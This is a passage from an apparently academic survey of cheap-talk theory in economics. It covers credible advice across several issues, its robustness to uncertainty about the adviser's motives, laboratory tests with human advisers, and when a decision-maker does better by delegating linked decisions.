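The general proof uses the same rotation. It takes a line through any point inside the range of possible facts, with one message for each side. If one message is worth more to the adviser than the other, a half turn reverses this, because the line is back where it started but the messages have swapped sides. The estimates change continuously as the line turns, so at some angle along the way the two messages must be worth the same. They still convey information, because they lead to estimates on opposite sides of the line.

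With more than two issues, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and Chakraborty and Harbaugh use the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, a result in topology, to show that a suitable angle exists. With only one issue, the line becomes a point, which can be moved along the scale but not rotated.

The method also works for an adviser who wants one estimate high and the other low. Suppose a political campaign knows the quality of its own candidate and of the opponent, and its payoff is 4*a*₁ − *a*₂. The dividing line now slopes downwards. Praise for its own candidate raises the estimate of that candidate to 0.56 and of the opponent to 0.74. An attack on the opponent lowers the estimates to 0.44 for its own candidate and 0.26 for the opponent. Each message is credible because it moves one of the estimates against the campaign's interest.

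### How much she can reveal

An adviser with linear preferences, like the network, can add detail by repeating the procedure. Suppose it has played up the second scandal, so the estimates are 0.44 and 0.74. It can divide the region above the old line with a new line through that point, and turn the new line until the two new messages are worth the same. The old estimates are an average of the new ones and the payoff is linear, so the new messages must be worth 2.5 on average. Since they are worth the same, each is worth 2.5. Dividing the lower region in the same way gives four messages, all worth 2.5, so the network has no reason to lie.

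With enough divisions, some message will produce estimates as close as one likes to any given point on the line 4*a*₁ + *a*₂ = 2.5. Along that line, the estimate of the second scandal ranges from 0 to 1, but the estimate of the first ranges only from 0.375 to 0.625. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that, with *N* issues, an adviser with linear preferences can reveal almost everything on *N* − 1 dimensions, whatever her weights and the distribution of the facts.

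The network cares only about 4θ₁ + θ₂, and the audience's estimate of that combination stays at 2.5 whatever message the network sends. If some message raised the estimate, the network would always send that message.

### Who gains from the talk

The network gains nothing by being informative, since it gets 2.5 either way. Other advisers can gain if their preferences are quasiconvex, meaning that if an adviser likes two sets of estimates equally, she never likes an average of them more. The estimates before she speaks are an average of the estimates her messages lead to, and in equilibrium she likes all of those equally. Talk therefore cannot hurt her, and if her preferences are strictly quasiconvex, it makes her better off whatever the facts turn out to be. If she instead never likes the average less (quasiconcave preferences), talk cannot help her.

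A seller who wants to sell one of two products has quasiconvex preferences, because the buyer will take only the better one. Suppose the value of each product, and of the buyer's alternative to buying, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Without advice, the buyer expects 1/2 from either product and buys with probability 1/2. If the seller says which product is better, the buyer expects 2/3 from that one and buys with probability 2/3. The buyer's expected payoff also rises, from 0.625 to 0.722.

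In an auction, the same kind of statement can hurt the seller. Suppose a product has two attributes, such as its short-run and long-run value, and the *n* bidders weight them differently. If the seller says which attribute is stronger, the bidders who give that attribute more weight bid more and the others bid less. This helps the product reach someone who values it, but it weakens competition. In Chakraborty and Harbaugh's uniform example, expected revenue is 1/2 without advice and (2/3) × *n*/(*n* + 1) with it. Advice therefore lowers revenue to 0.44 with two bidders, leaves it at 0.50 with three, and raises it to 0.53 with four.

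A single decision-maker never loses from the advice, but several who act together can. In the paper's example, a defence lawyer addresses two groups of jurors, treated here as two people. One cares whether the defendant is technically guilty and the other whether he deserves punishment. The lawyer knows the strength of the case on each aspect, θ₁ and θ₂, and the jurors form estimates of them, *a*₁ and *a*₂. Each juror votes to convict if his estimate exceeds a private threshold, and conviction requires both votes. The strengths and thresholds are all uniform between 0 and 1, so the chance of conviction is *a*₁*a*₂. If the defendant is convicted, each juror's payoff is the true strength of the case on his aspect minus his threshold. Otherwise it is 0.

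Without advice, both estimates are 1/2 and the chance of conviction is 1/4. If the lawyer says which part of the case is weaker, the estimate for that part falls to 1/3, the other rises to 2/3, and the chance of conviction falls to 2/9. The lawyer gains, but each juror's expected payoff falls from 0.063 to 0.056.

Either juror would be glad to hear the advice if the other did not hear it. But the advice also makes the other juror more likely to acquit when the first wants a conviction. In this example, a juror's average payoff from each conviction is 1/4 with or without advice, so he loses only because convictions become rarer. A longer and more detailed speech makes acquittal even more likely and increases the jurors' loss.

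### A general theory of transparent motives

Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, extend the analysis from estimating the facts to almost any decision. They keep the assumption that the adviser's preferences are known and don't depend on the facts. They find that such an adviser can gain credibility by putting less information in the message she would most like to send.

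In their main example, a think tank advises a lawmaker who can pass reform 1, pass reform 2 or do nothing. One reform is good and the other is bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker passes a reform only if he is at least 3/4 sure it is good, and he is indifferent at exactly 3/4. The think tank gets a payoff of 2 if he passes reform 2, 1 if he passes reform 1 and 0 if he does nothing, whichever reform is good.

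If the lawmaker believed every recommendation, the think tank would always recommend reform 2. Instead, it can recommend reform 2 whenever that reform is good and one third of the time when it is bad. A lawmaker who hears "reform 2" is exactly 3/4 sure that the reform is good, and he passes it half the time. The recommendation "reform 1" is always true, so he always passes that reform. Both recommendations are worth 1 to the think tank, so it is willing to follow this pattern.

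With the general theorem, one can find the adviser's best equilibrium payoff without working out an equilibrium. If she could commit to a rule for revealing information under which every message gives her at least *s*, and *s* is at least what she would get by saying nothing, then some cheap-talk equilibrium gives her exactly *s*. She can make any message that gives her more than *s* less informative, until it gives her exactly *s*. In the example, complete honesty gives the think tank at least 1 in every case, and no rule guarantees it more, so 1 is the most it can get in equilibrium.

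The think tank would do better if it could commit to the diluted rule. The lawmaker could then pass reform 2 every time he heard it recommended, since he is indifferent between passing and rejecting it, and the think tank's expected payoff would be 5/3. Without commitment, he must reject half of these recommendations, because otherwise the think tank would never recommend reform 1. Lipnowski and Ravid show that with finitely many possible facts and actions, for almost all prior beliefs, either the adviser can get her best feasible outcome by cheap talk or she would strictly gain from being able to commit.

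The lost payoff benefits no one. If a good reform is worth 1 to the lawmaker and a bad one is worth -3, his expected gain is 1/3 whether he passes reform 2 half the time or every time it is recommended. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information*, find more generally that, under mild assumptions, when the adviser's payoff doesn't depend on the facts, any cheap-talk equilibrium in which her advice changes the decision is inefficient. Some other feasible outcome would make one party better off without hurting the other, although they may not be able to reach it by talking.

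If a seller has several equally promising products and doesn't care which one she sells, then in the best equilibrium she names the best product. Lipnowski and Ravid prove that no other equilibrium is better for her or for the buyer. In the uniform example, the chance of a sale with *n* products is *n*/(*n* + 1), so it reaches 90% with nine.

Their theory also shows that advice on a single issue can be credible if the adviser does not always want to move the action in the same direction. For example, a broker who earns a fee on every trade doesn't care whether the investor buys or sells. She can therefore say truthfully whether his ideal holding is above or below the median, provided that both messages would lead to trades of the same size.

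Lipnowski and Ravid also show how far the 2010 result extends. Whenever there are at least three possible states of the world, some message can credibly change the decision-maker's beliefs, but it need not change what he does. A lawmaker who needs to be 3/4 sure, for example, may become better informed and still pass nothing. The news audience always reacts because its actions are its estimates.

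### When the decision-maker is slightly unsure of her motives

All these equilibria require the adviser to be exactly indifferent between her messages. *Robust Communication* (2025) points out that she is therefore willing to be honest but has no incentive to be.

Diehl and Kuzmics made this the main objection in 2021. According to the summary of their result in *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (Steg, Garashli, Greinecker and colleagues, 2023), slight uncertainty about the adviser's preferences eliminates every equilibrium of the 2010 model in which advice matters, even if those preferences still don't depend on the facts.

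To see why, suppose the news network's audience knows only that the network gives the first scandal between 3.9 and 4.1 times the weight of the second, with every ratio in that range equally likely. For any two messages that lead to different estimates, at most one ratio makes the network indifferent between them, and the chance that the network has exactly that ratio is zero. With a higher ratio it always plays up the first scandal, and with a lower one it always plays up the second. Its choice of message reveals something about its weights but nothing about the scandals, so the audience ignores it. The same is true if the range is narrowed to between 3.999 and 4.001.

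The argument assumes that different possible advisers are never indifferent between the same two sets of estimates. This is always true of advisers who weigh two issues differently, but it can fail with three issues. The audience may know how the network weighs the second scandal against the third and be unsure only about the weight on the first. The network can then still compare the second and third, provided the comparison doesn't change the audience's estimate of the first.

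In the appendix to the 2010 paper, Chakraborty and Harbaugh reach more favourable conclusions because they consider other kinds of uncertainty. They first suppose that the adviser has one of a few possible sets of preferences. If there are more issues than sets, there is a pair of messages between which every possible adviser is indifferent. For example, a salesperson might give three products weights of either (2, 1, 1) or (1, 2, 1). A message that raises the buyer's estimate of the third product by 0.3 and lowers each of the others by 0.1 leaves the salesperson's payoff unchanged in both cases, so the buyer doesn't need to know which product she favours.

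They also consider a decision-maker who is almost certain of the adviser's preferences. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the network's ratio is 4 and a 10% chance that it is 10. The more partisan network always plays up the first scandal, and the audience allows for this. The dividing line stays where it was, but playing up the first scandal now leads to estimates of 0.55 and 0.30 instead of 0.56 and 0.26. Playing up the second has the same effect as before.

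The strength of the objection depends on whether any one set of preferences has a substantial probability. With 100 equally likely ratios and two messages, at most one ratio would make the network indifferent between the messages, so its message would depend on the facts at most 1% of the time. A decision-maker who knows roughly what an adviser wants is usually closer to this position than to being 90% sure of an exact ratio, so the objection is strong as a claim about exact equilibrium.

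But an adviser gains very little by exploiting this kind of uncertainty. If the audience assumes a ratio of 4 and the true ratio is 4.1, the network adds only 0.012 to a total payoff of about 2.5 by always playing up the first scandal, so even a slight reluctance to lie would keep it honest.

Chakraborty and Harbaugh use a small cost of lying in their last robustness result, which concerns an adviser who does care about the facts. Her loss is the distance between the actions and her ideal, and her biases are very large. Suppose they are in the ratio 4 to 1 and the decision-maker uses the network's dividing line. She would then want to lie in about 3% of states. With biases of 4 and 1, the most she could gain is about 0.007, and with biases of 400 and 100, it is about 0.00006. As the biases grow, any fixed cost of lying eventually outweighs the gain. (With squared losses, the cost would have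 to grow along with the biases.)

If an adviser can lie without penalty, even a slight interest in accuracy rules out some of the equilibria. The network can use a dividing line through any point in the square, at whatever angle makes the two messages worth the same to it. A very biased adviser who still cares about the facts needs a line that runs almost exactly along her direction of conflict, which here has a slope of about 1/4. The line in the earlier example, with biases of 400 and 100, meets this condition. It also works for the network, because both messages are worth 2.5. The line through the centre, with a slope of 0.36, works for the network but not for her.

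Advice can also be more robust when the adviser cares a little about accuracy, because she then strictly prefers one message in nearly every state. Barton (2024), in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, finds that persuasion is generically impossible when the adviser's preferences are private and unrelated to the facts, but that making those preferences depend slightly on the facts is enough to support robust equilibria. For decisions with only two possible states, Steg and colleagues identify which equilibria survive this change. Not all of them do, but a 2025 version of the paper reports that at least one surviving equilibrium always gives the adviser her best equilibrium payoff.

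The decision-maker may also have private information, which leaves the adviser unsure how he will react. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023) examines this case with two states and an adviser whose preferences don't depend on the state. A tiny amount of private information for the decision-maker leaves the adviser's best payoff unchanged in some problems and lowers it in others, though some informative equilibria may still survive when it does.

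## Laboratory tests with human advisers, 2011 to the present

Theory can show that an adviser might be believed on several linked issues, but babbling, in which the advice carries no information, is always possible too, so theory alone can't predict what people will do. Since 2011, economists have tested some of these models by paying people to play them. The experimenters create the biases by choosing how much each player earns from each outcome, and they know the true state in every round, so they can count how often advisers lie.

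Earlier experiments had one adviser and one issue. Vespa and Wilson (2016) summarize the results in *Communication with multiple senders*. Advice became less informative as the adviser's bias grew, as Crawford and Sobel predicted, but advisers told the truth more often than they would in equilibrium, and decision-makers were too ready to believe them. This is a problem for tests with several issues, because advisers may report honestly only because they dislike lying. Comparing two versions of a game that differ in one feature is more informative, since a dislike of lying should affect both about equally.

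### Two facts with two values each

Lai and colleagues tested Battaglini's construction on 492 students at National Taiwan University between 2011 and 2013. They ran four sessions of each of eight versions of the game. Students kept the same role for 50 rounds but played with different partners.

The state has a horizontal part (left or right) and a vertical part (up or down), and all four combinations are equally likely. The decision-maker chooses a combination and earns 50 points if it matches the state and at most 20 if it doesn't. Adviser 1 is meant to be trusted on the horizontal part and adviser 2 on the vertical part.

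In the "aligned" versions, adviser 1 always earns more if the horizontal action matches the state, whatever the vertical action is. In the "unaligned" versions, there is one state in which this fails. When the state is left and down, adviser 1 earns:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 15 | 60 |
| Down | 20 | 0 |

If adviser 2's honest report fixes the vertical action at "down", adviser 1 prefers "left" and tells the truth, but she would want "right" if the vertical action were "up". She should therefore be honest if she is at least 9/13 (69%) sure that adviser 2 will be. Adviser 2 faces a similar problem when the state is right and up. Full revelation is an equilibrium in both the aligned and the unaligned two-adviser games.

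Lai and colleagues also made three other changes:

- In the "relabelled" versions, they swapped the names of some states and actions. Adviser 1's question then became whether the state was one of the pair left-up and right-down, or one of the other two.
- In some versions, each adviser could answer only her own question. In the others, she recommended a full combination.
- In one version, they removed the state right-down.

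The table gives the results for the last 30 rounds. "Truthful" means truthful on the adviser's own question.

| Version | Adviser 1 truthful | Adviser 2 truthful | Decision-maker matches the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser, unaligned | 69% | – | 39% |
| One adviser, aligned | 99% | – | 45% |
| Two advisers, unaligned | 77% | 75% | 48% |
| Two advisers, aligned | 89% | 94% | 73% |
| Two advisers, relabelled | 72% | 73% | 46% |
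| Two advisers, unaligned, own question only | 96% | 91% | 84% |
| Two advisers, relabelled, own question only | 92% | 94% | 84% |
| Same as unaligned, own question only, but with three states | 77% | 72% | 67% |

A decision-maker who guessed would match the state 25% of the time, or 33% with three states. In equilibrium, he would match it half the time with one adviser and always with two. A second adviser helped, but much less than the theory allows unless the advisers' interests were aligned or their messages were restricted. With only four sessions per version, the statistical tests have little power. Still, for each of these three effects, every session of the better version outperformed every session of the worse one.

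The aligned game with one adviser is a simple test of whether a decision-maker will trust an adviser only where their interests agree. Decision-makers matched the horizontal part of the state 89% of the time but the vertical part only 50%, no better than chance. Lai and colleagues found none of the usual excess honesty in their one-adviser games. They suggest that advisers who could be truthful about part of the state felt less need to tell the whole truth.

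### Why advisers lied

When the state was left-down in the unaligned game with two advisers and full recommendations, adviser 1 told the truth 26% of the time and recommended right-up, her favourite outcome, 47% of the time.

Distrust of adviser 2 doesn't explain this. The experimenters asked advisers to predict each other's messages. In this state, adviser 1 expected adviser 2 to say "down" 96% of the time, well above the 69% she needed.

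The decision-makers' reactions better explain the lying. Suppose adviser 1 recommends right-up and adviser 2 recommends left-down. In Battaglini's equilibrium, the decision-maker takes "right" from adviser 1 and "down" from adviser 2, which leaves adviser 1 with nothing. Decision-makers did this only 52% of the time, and 33% of the time they followed adviser 1 and chose right-up. As a result, adviser 1 earned almost as much by lying (21.2 points on average for recommending right-up) as by telling the truth (21.3). In the aligned game, decision-makers who received the same pair of recommendations combined them correctly 80% of the time.

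Letting each adviser answer only her own question largely solved the problem. In the states where interests were unaligned, truthful answers rose from 33–43% to 79–89%, and decision-makers nearly always followed the answers. The restriction is unnecessary in theory, because the decision-maker can ignore what an adviser says on the other question, but people found that hard to do when the advisers seemed to contradict each other.

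With one state removed, the advisers' answers could again contradict each other, as Ambrus and Takahashi's theory predicts. If right-down is impossible, the answers "right" and "down" cannot both be true. To keep both advisers honest, the decision-maker would have to respond to this pair of answers with left-up at least 80% of the time, even though left-up is correct only if both advisers are wrong. Decision-makers chose it 21% of the time and usually believed one adviser or the other. So if adviser 2 was honest in the state left-down, adviser 1 could expect about 36 points from saying "right" and only 20 from telling the truth. Adviser 1 told the truth in that state 40% of the time, down from 89%.

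When the experimenters later asked decision-makers which state they would infer from such a contradiction, none named left-up. This supports Battaglini's view that equilibria that depend on strange beliefs are unlikely to occur.

The game is small enough for players to see every payoff on one screen, which makes it a favourable test of the theory. Players also don't have to work out what to ask each adviser, because the payoffs make the right question obvious.

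### Combining advice across issues

Vespa and Wilson made that step part of the test. Their subjects, 249 students at New York University, played a game in which the state was a position on each of two circles, in whole degrees, giving 129,600 possible states. Two advisers knew the state, and each recommended a position on both circles to a decision-maker. Because the positions were on circles, no pair of recommendations could point to an impossible state. In each round that counted for payment, a player earned $20 if the decision-maker chose that player's ideal positions, and $8 less for every 45° away from them, down to a minimum of $5.

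The three versions differed only in the directions of the advisers' biases, which were always about 60° in size and at right angles to each other. In the simplest, each adviser was biased on one circle and unbiased on the other, so the decision-maker could follow the unbiased adviser on each. In the hardest, adviser 1 wanted the first position 45° lower and the second 45° higher, while adviser 2 wanted both 45° higher. Full revelation is possible in every version.

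In the hardest version, suppose both true positions are 100°. Adviser 1 recommends 40° and 160°, and adviser 2 recommends 130° on both circles. Each has exaggerated in the direction of her own bias. Adviser 1's exaggerations cancel out if the decision-maker adds her two figures, which gives 200°. Adviser 2's cancel out if he subtracts one of her figures from the other, which gives 0°. The two positions therefore add up to 200° and are equal, so both must be 100°.

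A decision-maker who treats each circle separately can't do this. On the first circle, where the advisers' biases are opposed, he might average 40° and 130° to get 85°. On the second, where both advisers want a higher position, he might take the lower figure, 130°, and subtract the bias of 45°, which also gives 85°. Vespa and Wilson found that these were the most common approaches.

They estimated how much decision-makers adjusted their choice on one circle for each degree of disagreement between the advisers on the other circle. The last column of the table gives decision-makers' improvement over having no advice in the final five rounds, as a share of the largest possible improvement.

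| Adviser 1's biases | Adviser 2's biases | Adjustment in theory | Adjustment people made (first circle, second circle) | Improvement achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, 60° | 60°, 0° | 0 | 0.00, 0.07 | 77% |
| −30°, 50° | 50°, 30° | −0.44 | −0.11, 0.02 | 56% |
| −45°, 45° | 45°, 45° | −0.50 | 0.02, −0.05 | 39% |

In the two harder versions, none of the adjustments people made was statistically distinguishable from zero, though they responded sensibly within each circle, for example by giving more weight to the less biased adviser. They chose exactly the right pair of positions in 58 of 240 cases in the simplest version and in 1 of 665 cases in the other two versions combined.

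Generosity towards the advisers can't explain this, because in the final five rounds decision-makers responded to recommendations from earlier rounds and their choices affected nobody else's pay. Practice didn't seem to help either, since the results were much the same in another version where subjects spent the final 15 rounds, instead of five, as decision-makers.

Vespa and Wilson attribute most of the losses in the harder versions to decision-makers' mistakes, and they emphasise the failure to use information from the other circle. Their own figures suggest that this failure mattered less than other problems. In the hardest version, the ideal response to the recommendations people actually received would have achieved 72% of the possible improvement, and the best simple rule that treats each circle separately would have achieved 59%. Decision-makers achieved 39%. Ignoring the other circle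 therefore accounts for about 13 percentage points of the shortfall. Another 28 points were out of reach because the advisers' exaggerations were too erratic, and the remaining 20 reflect mistakes that even the simple rule would have avoided. (In 28% of cases, for instance, decision-makers chose a position on the wrong side of the first circle.)

However, treating issues separately could become more harmful over time. Vespa and Wilson point out that averaging opposed recommendations gives both advisers a reason to exaggerate more.

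Decision-makers in the relabelled game of Lai and colleagues also had to combine information across issues, and they succeeded. When adviser 1 said the state was "left-up or right-down" and adviser 2 said it was "up", they almost always chose left-up. They only had to eliminate one option, whereas Vespa and Wilson's subjects had to use one set of exaggerated numbers to correct another. How a decision-maker asks his questions may therefore matter more than the theory implies. Vespa and Wilson suggest arranging the issues so that each adviser has a question on which she is unbiased, although neither experiment shows that decision-makers can find such an arrangement themselves.

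Neither experiment tested Battaglini's most surprising claim, that the size of the biases doesn't matter. Vespa and Wilson kept the size roughly constant and used only biases at right angles. In both experiments, the advisers knew the state exactly and everyone knew the biases, so the results provide little evidence about advisers who make mistakes or hide their motives.

### Two audiences and biased committees

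Battaglini and Makarov (2014), in *Cheap talk with multiple audiences*, tested Farrell and Gibbons's model, in which one adviser speaks to more than one decision-maker. They varied the conflict of interest and compared games with and without a second audience. Advisers conveyed more information when the game had an equilibrium in which they revealed what they knew than when babbling was the only equilibrium. Adding a second audience also changed what advisers communicated to the first. According to Vespa and Wilson, some advisers were more honest than the theory predicts, but advisers with several audiences still responded strategically.

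This is evidence that people adjust a message when it affects a second action. But both audiences in Farrell and Gibbons's model care about the same fact, so the experiment doesn't show whether advisers understand that one fact can be evidence about another.

*Cheap Talk with Multiple Strategically Interacting Audiences* (Li and Peeters, 2016) reports an experiment in which an established firm had a reason to understate demand to two potential entrants. The firm's messages were more truthful than theory predicts, and the potential entrants learned from them. But their entry decisions were no more efficient than without communication, because they didn't make the best use of what they had learned.

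The committee experiment in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* supports Krehbiel's outlier principle, but it covers only one issue, so it can't test Battaglini's claim that extreme biases matter much less when there are several issues.

### Comparisons and correlated facts

There is less experimental evidence on theories with a single adviser. According to Vespa and Wilson, *Biased recommendations* (Chung and Harbaugh, 2014) tested advisers whose preferences don't depend on the facts and found broad support for the 2010 theory of persuasion by cheap talk. In a laboratory the experimenter sets the payoffs, so this support doesn't show how well such advice works when the decision-maker has to guess what the adviser wants.

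None of these experiments directly tests whether a bias on one issue spoils advice on another through an information spillover. The closest comparison is between the two one-adviser games of Lai and colleagues. Suppose the adviser in the unaligned game honestly reports only "left" or "right". The decision-maker will choose "up" either way, because "up" earns him 35 points on average and "down" earns him 30. When the state is left-down, the adviser then gets 60 points for saying "right" and only 15 for saying "left". Advisers were truthful on the horizontal question 69% of the time in this game, close to the 75% expected in equilibrium, compared with 99% in the aligned game.

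So what happens on one issue can ruin advice on another. But the two facts in this game are independent, and the adviser lies because her preferred horizontal action depends on the vertical one. The issues are therefore linked through payoffs, not through information as in Levy and Razin's argument.

In the three-state game, removing right-down gives "right" and "down" a correlation of −0.5. But it also allowed the advisers' answers to contradict each other, so the experiment can't separate the effect of correlation from the effect of possible contradictions.

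Among more recent experiments, *Cheap talk games with two-senders and different modes of communication* (2021) compares ways for two advisers to communicate, and *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, by Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, compares one adviser with two who have opposed interests. Misreporting is costly in the latter experiment, so its game isn't cheap talk.

A direct test would need an adviser who is biased on only the first of two issues, and payoffs that are summed across the two. It would vary only the correlation between the facts. Any correlation should make her distort her report on the second issue.

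Vespa and Wilson's results give a reason to doubt that the distortion would be as large as predicted. Their subjects treated the issues separately, which kept them from combining two advisers' reports. If the decision-maker does the same, the adviser's report on the second issue won't affect his action on the first, so she has no reason to lie. But the facts in their experiment were independent, and people may find it easier to see that one fact is evidence about another than to use one exaggeration to correct another.

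## Which linked decisions to hand over and which to keep, 2002 to 2026

A decision-maker who learns little from an adviser can let her choose the action instead. Delegation uses everything she knows, but he has to accept her bias. With several issues, he can also hand over some decisions and keep others, or let her choose within limits that cover all of them. What he hands over affects how honestly she advises him on the decisions he keeps.

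### A single decision

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that a decision-maker does better by handing a decision to an adviser than by asking for advice, as long as the conflict between their interests is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty about the facts.

The uniform example from the start of the report shows why. If the adviser controls the action, she sets it at θ + *b* and he loses *b*². If he keeps the decision and she gives the best advice possible with *N* messages, he loses

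1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3,

which is more than *b*² whenever *N* is at least 2. So handing over the decision is better at every bias at which advice conveys anything. It also beats deciding without advice up to a bias of 0.289, where *b*² reaches 1/12.

He can do better still by letting her choose any action up to a ceiling. The best ceiling is 1 − *b*, which reduces his loss to *b*² − 4*b*³/3 and helps at any bias below 1/2. Dessein also found that the decision-maker should sometimes hand the decision to an intermediary. At a bias of 0.3, for example, he loses 0.083 by deciding alone and 0.090 by letting the adviser decide. If he appoints someone with a bias of 0.15, the adviser can credibly send that person one of two messages, and the decision-maker's loss falls to 0.066. Keeping a veto over the adviser's choice usually makes the decision-maker worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

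### Why more issues favour advice

Advice does better relative to handing over decisions when there are several issues. Handing over every decision gives the decision-maker a loss of *b*² per issue however many there are, while a ranking becomes more precise as the number of issues grows. Chakraborty and Harbaugh make this point about a manager who wants the highest possible action on each of two projects. If she has full control, she chooses the maximum for both. If the facts are uniformly distributed, the decision-maker's expected loss is then 1/3 per project, compared with 1/12 if he ignores her and 1/18 if she ranks the projects.

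For an adviser with the same bias on every issue, the table shows when a complete ranking is better than delegation.

| Issues ranked | Loss per issue with a ranking | Beats full delegation if the bias exceeds | Beats a separate ceiling on each issue if the bias exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.236 | 0.307 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.167 | 0.193 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.123 | 0.136 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.041 | 0.042 |

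However, a decision-maker who can commit to a list of options and delegate the choice among them never does worse than with cheap talk, as Chakraborty and Harbaugh note. For example, letting the adviser choose between the action pairs (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3) reproduces the ranking of two issues exactly. The decision-maker can often find a better list. If he only requires the two actions to add up to 1, his loss per issue falls to 1/24. With *N* independent issues and a fixed total of *N*/2, the loss per issue is 1/(12*N*), about half the loss from a ranking when *N* is large.

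### Four arrangements for two correlated issues

The problem is harder when a spillover spoils the adviser's own advice. As before, the two facts are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation *r*. The adviser wants the first action to be higher by *B* than the decision-maker does, but has no bias on the second. Suppose *B* is at least 3, so that she can credibly convey almost nothing if he keeps both decisions. The table gives his expected loss under four arrangements.

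| Arrangement | Loss on issue 1 | Loss on issue 2 | Total | Total if *B* = 10 and *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both and ask for advice | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Fix issue 1 first, then ask about issue 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hand over issue 1 and ask about issue 2 | *B*² | 0 | *B*² | 100 |
| Hand over issue 2, then decide issue 1 after seeing her choice | (1 − *r*)/2 | *B*² + (1 − *r*)/2 | *B*² + 1 − *r* | 100.5 |

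If the decision-maker sets the first action at 0 before he asks the adviser about the second issue, her answer can affect only the second action, on which they agree. She therefore tells the truth, which halves his loss.

He will be tempted to use her answer to revise the first action as well. With a correlation of 0.5, this would cut his average loss on the first issue from 1 to 0.75 if she stayed honest. But if she expects him to do this, she misreports as before, and he is back to a loss of about 2.

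So a promise may not be enough. He can instead make the first decision irreversible before he asks her, or give it to a colleague who will not hear her answer. He needs neither step in Battaglini's construction, because the other adviser's exact report already determines the first action.

Even a partial commitment can help. *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal* (Kolotilin, Li and Li, 2012) studies a single decision where the decision-maker can only rule out some actions in advance and then chooses freely from the rest. He gets better advice, but the actions he keeps are not ideal for him and lean towards what the adviser wants. In the uniform example with a bias of 0.3, ordinary advice is worthless. If he keeps only the actions 0.34 and 0.66, the adviser will honestly say whether the fact is below 0.2, and the decision-maker's loss falls from 0.083 to 0.058. Fixing the first action in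 advance is the extreme case, where he keeps only one action.

Handing over issue 1 also makes the adviser honest about the second issue, because she already gets the first action she wants. But the decision-maker then bears her whole bias on the first issue, so this is better than fixing the first action only if *B* is below 1. He can combine the two approaches by setting a ceiling on the first action. With *B* = 1, letting her choose the second action freely and the first up to 0.52 reduces his total loss to 0.64. When *B* is 3, the best ceiling is close to 0, which is almost the same as fixing the action.

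Letting the adviser decide the second issue carries a risk, even though she has no bias on it. If the decision maker looks at her choice before deciding the first issue, she will use that choice to influence him, much as she misreported the second fact when she could only advise.

In one equilibrium, he sets the first action at *a*₂ − *B*, where *a*₂ is her choice on the second issue. Her loss is then

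(*a*₂ − θ₁ − 2*B*)² + (*a*₂ − θ₂)²,

which is smallest when *a*₂ = (θ₁ + θ₂)/2 + *B*. The first action is therefore (θ₁ + θ₂)/2, which is exactly his best estimate of the first fact given what she chose.

He sees through the exaggeration, but the second action is still too high by *B* on average. He can discount an exaggerated message without loss, but an exaggerated action has real effects. If *B* = 10 and both facts are 0, she sets the second action at 10, although both of them want it at 0, because any lower choice would make him set the first action below 0. She is also worse off, with an expected loss of 200.5, compared with 101 if he had fixed the first action beforehand.

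He does learn something from her choice, since his loss on the first issue falls from 1 to 0.25 when *r* = 0.5. According to *Shared Control and Strategic Communication* (Alonso, 2009), earlier work by Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey and by Gautier and Paolini relied on this effect. In that work, a decision-maker hands over an early decision to learn from the adviser's choice. In this example, he loses more by getting the information this way than he gains from it. He should take the first decision before he sees her choice on the second, which he can then safely leave to her.

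### Giving the disputed decision to someone else

The decision-maker may be able to give the first decision to someone other than the adviser. If a colleague knows the first fact exactly and has a bias of only 0.5, giving him that decision results in a loss of 0.25. The adviser is then honest about the second issue, so the total loss is also 0.25.

In the 2022 working paper *Authority and Specialization under Informational Interdependence*, Habermacher considers a company whose headquarters must design two products. Both designs depend on the same two attributes, and the subsidiaries' managers have imperfect information about each attribute. A report on either attribute therefore affects both products.

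Suppose the first attribute has a weight of 3/4 in the first product and 1/4 in the second, and the second attribute has the reverse. If headquarters keeps both decisions, a manager's conflict with it over the second attribute is 3/4 of her bias on the second product plus 1/4 of her bias on the first. A manager with a large bias on the first product and none on the second may therefore misreport even the attribute that matters most for the second. If headquarters gives the decision on the first product to someone else, her reports to headquarters affect only the second product, where she has no bias, so she reports honestly.

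Habermacher calls this an indirect informational gain because the information improves a decision that headquarters has kept. The gain can be large. If the attributes are uniformly distributed and ten such managers each have one yes-or-no signal about each attribute, giving up the first product reduces headquarters' expected loss on the second from 0.052 to 0.009. Headquarters can also gain directly if the person who takes over the first product has views closer to the managers' and so hears more from them than headquarters would.

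Habermacher proves that handing over only the disputed product is best if there are enough managers of this kind and someone with a moderate bias is available to take it.

But biases on two products can offset each other, and then headquarters should keep both. Suppose a manager's biases are 1 on the first product and −3 on the second. Her net conflict over the first attribute is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−3) = 0, so she has no reason to misreport it while headquarters controls both products. If headquarters handed over the first product, only her bias of −3 on the second would matter, and headquarters could no longer trust her.

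Specialised managers can be more credible than managers who know about both attributes. Suppose headquarters relies on a manager only for the first attribute, and she has seen a low signal about it and a high signal about the second. She knows that if she honestly reports the low signal, headquarters will choose a lower action than it would if it knew both signals. If she already prefers a higher action than headquarters does, this gives her an extra reason to lie. A manager who has seen only the first signal lacks that reason. Habermacher concludes that headquarters benefits from restricting managers' access to information that it doesn't expect them to reveal.

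Delegation can also lead people to specialise in ways headquarters would not want. When people must pay to acquire information and report to a subsidiary that controls one product, some of them ignore that information's value for the other product. The subsidiary can then expect to receive less information, mostly about the attribute that matters most for its own product.

Kim and Rothenberg model lobbies that each know only their own field. They find that a lobby reveals more when its preferences in that field are closer to the legislator's and when the lobbies' interests conflict less. This result depends on how much the legislator himself knows, and they use it to predict when he will delegate to an expert.

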